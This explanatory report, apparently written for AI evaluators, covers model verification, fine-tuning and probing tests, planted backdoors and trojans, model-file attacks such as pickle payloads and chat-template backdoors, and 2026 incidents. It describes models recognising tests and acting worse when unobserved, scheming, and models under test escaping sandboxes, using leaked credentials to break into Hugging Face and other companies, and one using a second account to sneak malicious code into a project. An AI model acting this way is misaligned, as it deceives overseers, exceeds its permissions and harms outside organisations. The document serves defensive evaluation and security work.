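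Comparing exact answers also fails. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero, no service's outputs exactly matched those of their local copy. Token probabilities work better because they are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But they also vary slightly with the inference engine and hardware, and some companies don't provide them.

Later methods choose their questions more carefully. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries designed to avoid patterns that a host could recognise as an audit. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes trivial questions with one-token answers, which are cheap to ask many times. The choice of question strongly affects whether a test detects quantisation. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a prompt with many plausible answers exposed the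 4-bit copy of a very small model on 42% of queries, compared with 6% for a more predictable prompt. At the higher rate, a tester would need about 72 queries to catch a host that used the 4-bit copy for one request in ten.

Swapping in a different model is easier to detect. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 controls. KBF compares a reseller's endpoint with the developer's official one, so it also works for closed models.

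Safety researchers who access a model through an unofficial reseller may be testing a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model, and others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. A paper that relied on one of these endpoints could have made the official model look safer or more dangerous than it was.

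### Closed models before and after launch

All of these tests need a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the reference is the downloaded weights, and for a reseller's copy, it is the developer's endpoint. An evaluator checking the developer's own endpoint has neither, and can at best compare its answers with those saved from an earlier test.

This check matters most before a launch, because developers often keep training a model while outsiders are testing it. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. The preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private questions at the lower of two computing budgets. ARC Prize tested the released version in April 2025, and it scored 53% at the medium reasoning setting. OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model.

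Apollo Research similarly tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic released a later version, so Apollo's results apply to a model that the public never used. In this case the change was a reason to test early, but the later version needed its own tests.

Outsiders have a better chance of noticing a mismatch when the weights are public. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to the chatbot ranking LMArena, where it came second. People who downloaded Maverick found it behaved differently from the version on LMArena. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable one later ranked far lower.

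Models can also change after launch without a new name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give the example of GPT-4o, which became noticeably sycophantic after an update in April 2025. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

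As a partial remedy, OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint", a code in each reply that identifies the set-up that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months, with fixed settings, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. The steadiest, a dated version of GPT-4o that is supposed to stay fixed, returned its most common code only 18.8% of the time. The code can change with the hardware or server software while the weights stay the same, so an evaluator can infer very little from a new code. OpenAI now marks the feature as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface omits it.

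An evaluator with early access can still save several answers to each of a set of ordinary prompts, then use Model Equality Testing to compare them with the launched model's answers. With this test, Gao and colleagues could usually detect that a small Llama model had been trained further, even when the extra training was a single pass through 1,000 examples. But a new system prompt or filter could also cause a difference, and the evaluator couldn't tell which change was responsible. Finding no difference would be weak evidence if the developer wanted to hide a change, since it would already have received the prompts during the first test.

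*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many proposed checks rely on internal activity or trusted monitoring that hosted services don't provide. A developer could give the evaluator a signed hash of the tested weights and publish the hash of the released ones. That would let the evaluator hold the developer to a specific claim, but confirming that the endpoint runs those weights would require something like hardware attestation.

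## Tests that only access to the weights allows

Besides prompting the model, an evaluator who holds the right files can train it further, read or change the numbers inside the network as it runs, and replay a run exactly. A developer can offer some of this through an interface, but most closed-weight endpoints return only text.

### Fine-tuning to estimate what a misuser could reach

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, and anyone who downloads the weights can do it. An evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then gives the original and the copy the same test of dangerous knowledge or skill. The evaluator uses the copy's score to estimate how capable a misuser could make the model.

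Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much such tests can change an evaluation's verdict. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge. Eight snapshots from each method, plus one model published by other researchers, gave them 65 models to test. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 11 attacks, five of which changed only the prompt and six of which tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

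The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Guessing scores about 25%. The table gives results for the original model and for the best snapshot from four of the methods.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
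| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

The last column measures whether a method removed the dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest of the model:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − guessing)

RR lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 44 points and general ability by about one, which gives RR a score of 43 ÷ 45, or 0.96. An evaluator with only an endpoint would have seen WMDP-Bio accuracy of at most 28%, barely better than guessing, and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering with the weights raised accuracy to 66%.

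The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. The model could hardly have learned the missing biology from so little text, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. TAR resisted the attacks best, but it had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering can predict how well prompts that nobody has invented yet will work, which would make it useful for closed models too. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that the rest of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A fine-tuning result is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, though not a guaranteed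 upper limit. Nine further Llama variants, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, were also vulnerable to tampering.

Defences have improved since, but not by much. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the most fine-tuning that independent attackers have confirmed a defence can resist is several hundred steps, and even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Test results are also hard to compare, because researchers choose different attacks and settings. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common set of attacks, and it measures both how harmful a model becomes and how much general ability it keeps. The second measure matters because a model that complies with every request but has lost its skills is little use to an attacker.

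### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a much more expensive test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate almost to zero while preserving its scores on general science questions. They then trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking.

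The biology version was trained to do specialist tasks using a web browser. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three main tests. The comparison mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

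Training on 264 hacking challenges achieved less. The model improved slightly, if at all, on professional-level challenges and stayed below o3. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and practice at hacking did little to fix these. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

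OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even with the company's best training methods. The study also supported the decision to release because other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But the study may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

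Outside assessors reviewed this work but did not repeat it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the experiments needed equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the major labs have. OpenAI therefore gave the assessors a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on o4-mini, a closed model. The assessors then questioned OpenAI's researchers and recommended changes.

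METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to check a test called ProtocolQA more carefully, since it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' abilities, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training data that resembled ProtocolQA, as METR had also asked. OpenAI counts nine recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed, which OpenAI probably included in its nine.

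OpenAI partly addressed one item, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't show them to METR. METR's review did not cover whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison with the earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

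A review like this can find a bad test or a missing experiment, but it is much less likely to find a mistake that appears only when somebody reruns the training. Since OpenAI released the model, anyone with enough money has been able to try this, but without its private training software. As of March 2026, Casper and O'Brien's group knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

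### Reading and altering internal activity

At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects a pattern in them. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can distinguish a safety test from ordinary use. The evaluator runs the model on examples of both and averages the activations for each group.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If the average is (3, 1) for tests and (1, 2) for ordinary use, the difference is (2, −1). To score a new prompt with activations (2.5, 1), the evaluator multiplies each number by the matching number in the difference and adds the results, which gives 2.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 4. The same calculation gives 5 for the test average and 0 for the ordinary average. With a threshold halfway between them, at 2.5, the probe classifies the new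 prompt as one that the model treats as a test.

Steering uses the same difference to change the model's behaviour. Subtracting (2, −1) from (2.5, 1) leaves (0.5, 2), which scores −1, and the model continues its calculation from the altered numbers. If the model now behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

Developers have tried both methods on closed models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview. The possibility of being in a test came up 0.8% of the time in the model's written reasoning, while signs of it appeared 6.5% of the time in its internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed those signals in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

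In a related experiment, Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert, disobedient actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with the weights can make such edits freely, but most endpoints don't allow them.

Neither method gives certain answers. The probe may have learned some other difference between the two groups of prompts, such as length or formality. Steering can disturb parts of the calculation that have nothing to do with tests. A careful evaluator would try the probe on new kinds of prompts and compare the steering with a random change of the same size.

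### Repeating a run exactly

An evaluator who controls the weights, the inference engine and the random choices can make a model produce the same tokens again, though this may require slower software, such as Thinking Machines'.

Exact repetition helps evaluators find causes. If an AI agent deletes a log file at step 40 of a long task, the evaluator can restart from step 39, change one sentence in the instructions or one internal signal, and see whether the agent still deletes the file. If nothing else has changed, any difference is due to that edit. Through an endpoint, the evaluator would have to run both versions many times to separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation. Evaluators still need repeated runs to measure how often the agent deletes files, because an exact replay is only one sample.

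Keeping the files also lets other people check the result later. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to the same model allows independent replication and makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs. An evaluator who tested a closed model may be unable to repeat the test once the developer updates or withdraws the model.

### Released models with planted behaviours

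Auditors can't easily use ordinary models to check how well their methods work, because nobody knows for certain what hidden behaviours those models have. Some researchers therefore plant a known behaviour in a model and share the weights, so that auditors can test whether their methods detect it.

In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began TrojAI, a large-scale programme to detect trojans in AI models. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a traffic sign. NIST built the test models and ran a public leaderboard. An early practice set contained 1,000 image classifiers, half of them with a trojan. Teams could develop their detectors on models like these, and NIST then ran the detectors on models it had kept back.

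*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways of finding trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has similar models for comparison, but the signs of a trojan become too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that would set off the hidden behaviour. For example, if the same small patch makes a classifier call every image a speed-limit sign, the model probably has a trojan. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, though it needed far more computing.

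The teams also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows mainly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. A detector can therefore find a real weakness in a model that nobody has sabotaged. Methods that worked for images often needed a lot of reworking for text, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Removing a trojan completely without harming the model is also an unsolved problem.

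Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a more recent set for language models, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The combinations gave 56 models.

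The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
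| Chat and many generated prompts that make the model write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat and many generated openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. On the easiest group of models, these internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did particularly badly because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

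The hardest models were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool did more than 2.1 percentage points better than ordinary chat.

These rates probably overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, where it wouldn't get ten guesses. Every AuditBench model also has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. TrojAI included both clean and altered models, which made it better suited to measuring false alarms.

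### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send prompts. With access to the model's internals, auditors can build stronger attacks, examine how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also calls for access to information about training and deployment, since auditors can't tell from the weights alone how a developer made or tested a model.

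However, many harms do show up in outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and notes that it works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and lets an auditor examine what the system does in practice. Asking a public chatbot thousands of medical questions is a sensible way to find out whether it gives dangerous medical advice, and reading its activations would add little.

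A model's outputs are weaker evidence when it may behave differently outside the test, as o3 did when Apollo and OpenAI edited its reasoning. They are also weak evidence of how an open-weight model will behave after people modify it. In Che and colleagues' experiment, prompt attacks failed to elicit knowledge that a few steps of fine-tuning recovered. An auditor therefore needs more than access to an endpoint to make a claim about the worst a model could do.

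A stronger objection is that white-box methods are immature. AuditBench supports this for tools that read or steer a model's internal activity, but the objection applies less to fine-tuning, which takes little compute and has repeatedly exposed abilities that prompts missed. People debating access often group fine-tuning with these tools, although the evidence for fine-tuning is much better.

AuditBench's best tools count as black-box because they don't look inside the network, but they need control over the exact text the model reads, including the markers that show whose turn it is. Anyone with the weights has this control, while many closed chat endpoints don't allow it. An auditor limited to ordinary chat would be closer to the 35.5% success rate than to 58.0%.

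Contests between human auditors provide some evidence that deeper access helps. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only query the model through an endpoint. The successful teams could search the training data as well as use the weights, so the contest doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. In another contest, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

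Even deep access doesn't guarantee a useful audit. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published after leading AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, makes this point in its title. In one small example from AuditBench, the agent had a tool for making the model continue plain text but never used it in two-thirds of the runs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but METR's review of gpt-oss illustrates the problem, since METR learned a lot about OpenAI's method and still couldn't check the threshold behind the verdict.

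Some risks lie outside the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To assess such risks, an auditor needs to see how the company trains, monitors and uses its models internally.

Black-box access is enough to support many claims about how a product behaves in ordinary use, but not a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or has no hidden aim. White-box access makes it much easier to test whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. Current methods still miss hidden aims too often for finding none to be very reassuring.

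### From open models to closed ones

Testing methods carry over from open models to closed ones better than test scores do. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows that probes and steering can work on a leading closed model when the tester has access. Fine-tuning also works on closed models. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers got past GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. Wallace and colleagues found that the open gpt-oss and the closed o4-mini did about equally well on biology after similar training to stop refusing. This result is useful, but both models come from one company, so it doesn't show that models from different companies would respond alike.

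The detection rates are much less likely to hold for other models. Che and colleagues tested only models derived from one small Llama model, and the main AuditBench results come from a single larger one. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces in a model's activity. A harmful tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the network. However, AuditBench's auditor was a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

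A tampering test on an open-weight model estimates what any capable person who downloads it could do, while the same test on a closed model estimates what could be done by someone who steals the weights or by a customer whom the developer allows to fine-tune the model.

A reassuring result on an open model also can't replace a test of a stronger closed one. Fine-tuning didn't raise gpt-oss to the High level in biology, but Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could already give meaningful help with known weapons. An evaluator would have to fine-tune Mythos 5.1 itself, on Anthropic's systems or in protected hardware, to learn how much more capable fine-tuning could make it.

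## Security risks from model files, containers and test environments

Downloading a model can put an evaluator at risk because the files come from a stranger and some of them are programs. Testing a model can also put others at risk. In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that models under test had attacked other people's systems.

### Pickle files

Pickle, the format that safetensors was meant to replace, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which Python runs as it loads the file. Most only put names and numbers in place, but some can fetch a function on the machine and call it. Whoever wrote the file can therefore make the computer delete data or send passwords elsewhere before anyone prompts the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a checker can't just ban these instructions, because legitimate models also use them to rebuild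 complicated objects.

Estimates of how common pickle files are depend on which models researchers count. *PickleBall* (2025) reports them in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues applied the same download threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. Developers have probably moved away from pickle for new models, while people continue to download old ones. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study in which monthly downloads from pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

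One defence is a restricted loader, which allows only the functions on an approved list, but it can also block harmless models. The loader described in *PickleBall* failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from YOLO, a family of image detectors. An evaluator can usually download a safetensors copy instead, which is easier.

### Custom code in the repository

Standard libraries may not support a model with a new architecture, so the developer puts Python files for it in the repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user switches on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code can then do anything the user's own programs can do. A model that needs this code won't load without it, so a tester in a hurry has a strong reason to switch the option on.

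Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted the repositories with such code on several hubs. The three largest were:

| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | about 69,000 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | about 193,000 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | about 2.1 million |

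They identified many of these by file name, so the totals may include some models that load without the extra code. The share is small, but it includes well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1.

A program that looks for bad coding practice flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Most of its findings were trivial, but 4,415 concerned code that downloads other files without verifying them. An evaluator who pins the repository to one commit still has no control over files that its code downloads from elsewhere.

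Careless code is much more common than malicious code, but Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways malicious code could reach users. An attacker could upload a copy of a good model with malicious code added and present it as an improved version, take over a trusted developer's account, or alter the files on their way to the user.

The best defence is to leave the option off and use a serving engine that already supports the architecture, as testers can with GLM-5.3. If no engine supports it, the evaluator has to read the code first and then run it on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

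### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program too, and the engine runs it for every request. In 2024, researchers showed that a template could run arbitrary code on the user's machine through llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF files. Running templates in a restricted environment prevents this.

A chat template can still be used for an attack through its normal function, which is to write the text the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, built templates that add hidden instructions when the user's message contains a chosen phrase and otherwise behave normally. In tests on 18 models, including the phrase reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. They measured no loss without it, so an evaluator would miss the backdoor unless the test prompts happened to include the phrase. A dishonest distributor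 could presumably use the same method to make a model look safer under test than it is.

People who use quantised copies are the most exposed to malicious templates, because a GGUF file includes its template and usually comes from someone other than the developer. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. These figures indicate the scale of possible exposure but don't count malicious templates.

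The files contained only 3,130 different templates, so checking them is fairly practical. An evaluator can extract the template from a copy of the model and compare it with the developer's original. Some differences will be legitimate fixes, such as a proposed change to make GLM-5.3's template work in llama.cpp, but the evaluator should be able to explain each one.

### What safetensors and hub scans leave open

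A safetensors file contains no executable code, so it removes pickle's risk of running malicious code when the file is loaded. It doesn't protect against malicious custom code or chat templates in the same repository, and the program that reads the file can still have bugs. Researchers have also hidden malware in the values of a model's weights, though it does nothing until another program extracts it.

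Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them. Of the 9,544 that Qin and colleagues found, it labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The other 685, including one from IBM with 2.6 million monthly downloads, had no valid result.

Most scanners look for the names of risky functions, but those functions can also have legitimate uses. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 files that Qin and colleagues considered harmless. Those 706 included all 21 files labelled "unsafe". With so many false alarms, users are likely to ignore the labels.

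Scanners also miss real attacks. A scanner and a loading program may look for the pickle data in different parts of an archive, in which case the scanner never reads what the program will run. None of the three scanners that Qin and colleagues tried could read files built this way. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and checks how the model uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The malicious files used attacks that DITTO's designers already knew, so it may do worse against new ones.

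Custom code and templates mostly escape these checks. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners, including PickleScan, on their repositories, and none flagged anything in the code that runs at loading. Hugging Face's automatic scans also did not flag the templates that Fogel and colleagues had altered.

Even a perfect file scan couldn't show that the weights behave well. Somebody could train a coding model to add a security hole whenever a request mentions a certain company. The new weights would have the same format and size as the old ones, and a scan would find no malicious instruction because the behaviour comes from billions of ordinary numbers acting together.

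A "safe" label means only that the scanner found nothing dangerous in a model file's loading instructions, so the weights could still contain harmful behaviour that someone planted. A hash would reveal that the weights had been changed, but only to someone who had the original's hash, and it wouldn't help if the developer had planted the behaviour. To look for such behaviour, an evaluator has to run the model or analyse its weights, and the TrojAI programme found that traditional detection methods don't scale to today's large language models.

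### An intake procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can deal with most of these risks before sending the first prompt.

1. Find the developer's own repository, record the full commit hash and download that commit.
2. Download it to a machine that holds no passwords or secret test prompts, using an access token that can only read.
3. Compare the files' hashes with a list the developer published somewhere else, and check the signature if there is one.
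4. Keep the safetensors or GGUF files and discard any pickle files. If the model comes only as pickle, convert it on a temporary machine with no network connection, and wipe that machine afterwards.
5. Leave custom code switched off. If the model needs it, read the code and download in advance anything it would fetch.
6. Compare the chat template with the developer's original.
7. Copy everything to a separate test machine with no internet connection, and start the engine there.
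8. Try to reach the internet from every environment the model will use. If any attempt succeeds, fix the network before testing.
9. Watch the network and test logs while the model runs.

A container needs the same caution as custom code, because starting it runs whatever program the sender put inside. A virtual machine gives better protection than an ordinary container because it has its own operating system instead of sharing the host's. Before disconnecting from the network, the evaluator should check that the container has everything it needs.

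Isolation is the most important of these precautions because it limits the damage from anything the other checks miss. It also protects outsiders from the model, if it works.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of working attacks that Z.ai also used for GLM-5.3. OpenAI (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never planned to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and ran them without its usual filters. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet.

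The models got out on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems to look for them. They used access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the web. They also used datasets that caused the company's servers to run code while processing them, so files made by strangers put the hub at risk as well as its users.

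According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four more online services. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and says the company's published software was clean.

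Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to the police and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. It told Hugging Face the next day and published its own account on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that somebody had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. Either better barriers or stopping the tests might have prevented the break-in.

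OpenAI has since shut down the prototype, tightened its network controls and extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its research. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but people also received the June alert and let the test continue.

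Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under federal computer-crime law.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and the testing company

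On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked another company during a test of the model's hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) names Meta's partner in the test as Irregular, an AI security start-up. The test environment should have been cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left it connected. The model exploited a weakness in the other company's systems and made changes inside them. Meta didn't name the company, and it was unclear whether the model had seen internal data. MacCarthy points out that the model had been on sale to programmers since 9 July.

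The model could reach the internet without defeating any barrier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular itself insisted this wasn't a "sandbox escape". OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar incidents in tests with Irregular. Google did too, but only in September, after a newspaper asked. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a record of these incidents, notes that Google had known since July that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment, although SiliconANGLE's article also links it to Irregular.

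Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six that had affected real organisations. Even at that rate, about one run in 23,500, a large developer carries out enough runs that more cases could occur. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic believes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped, so both steps belong in an evaluator's procedure.

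Evaluators can also create risks through settings they choose deliberately. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access for two hacking challenges, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 122 attempts, it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to vouch for it. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

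These cases all involve closed models, but MacCarthy mentions a report that the open-weight Kimi K3 also got out of its test environment, without breaking into anyone else's systems. Evaluators who run downloaded weights therefore need the same precautions.

After the disclosures, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned its containment, its monitoring and how it decides to reduce a model's safeguards for testing. A developer that reduces safeguards for an outside test depends on the tester's network settings, so it has good reason to check them itself.

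### Relying on one hub

*PickleFuzzer* reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026. Many evaluators get their models and test questions from the site, so one break-in could affect a large share of safety testing. The July intruders were looking for answers to a test and did not tamper with the public models, but someone with similar access and worse intentions might have tried to.

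An evaluator can prepare for this without much effort by keeping a copy of each tested model, with its hashes, so that work can continue if the hub goes down and later changes are easy to detect. A second source also helps. Many Chinese developers also upload their models to ModelScope, and comparing the two downloads would expose tampering on one of the sites, though not by someone who had taken over the developer's accounts on both.

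A private repository is only as secure as the hub that hosts it, so evaluators who need to keep test questions secret should store them elsewhere. OpenAI's report lists a private 731-megabyte CyberGym dataset among the files its models took. After the break-in, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens.

After commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This let the company go through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, without sending attack data to anyone else. Its main lesson was that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident, but it adds that this is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

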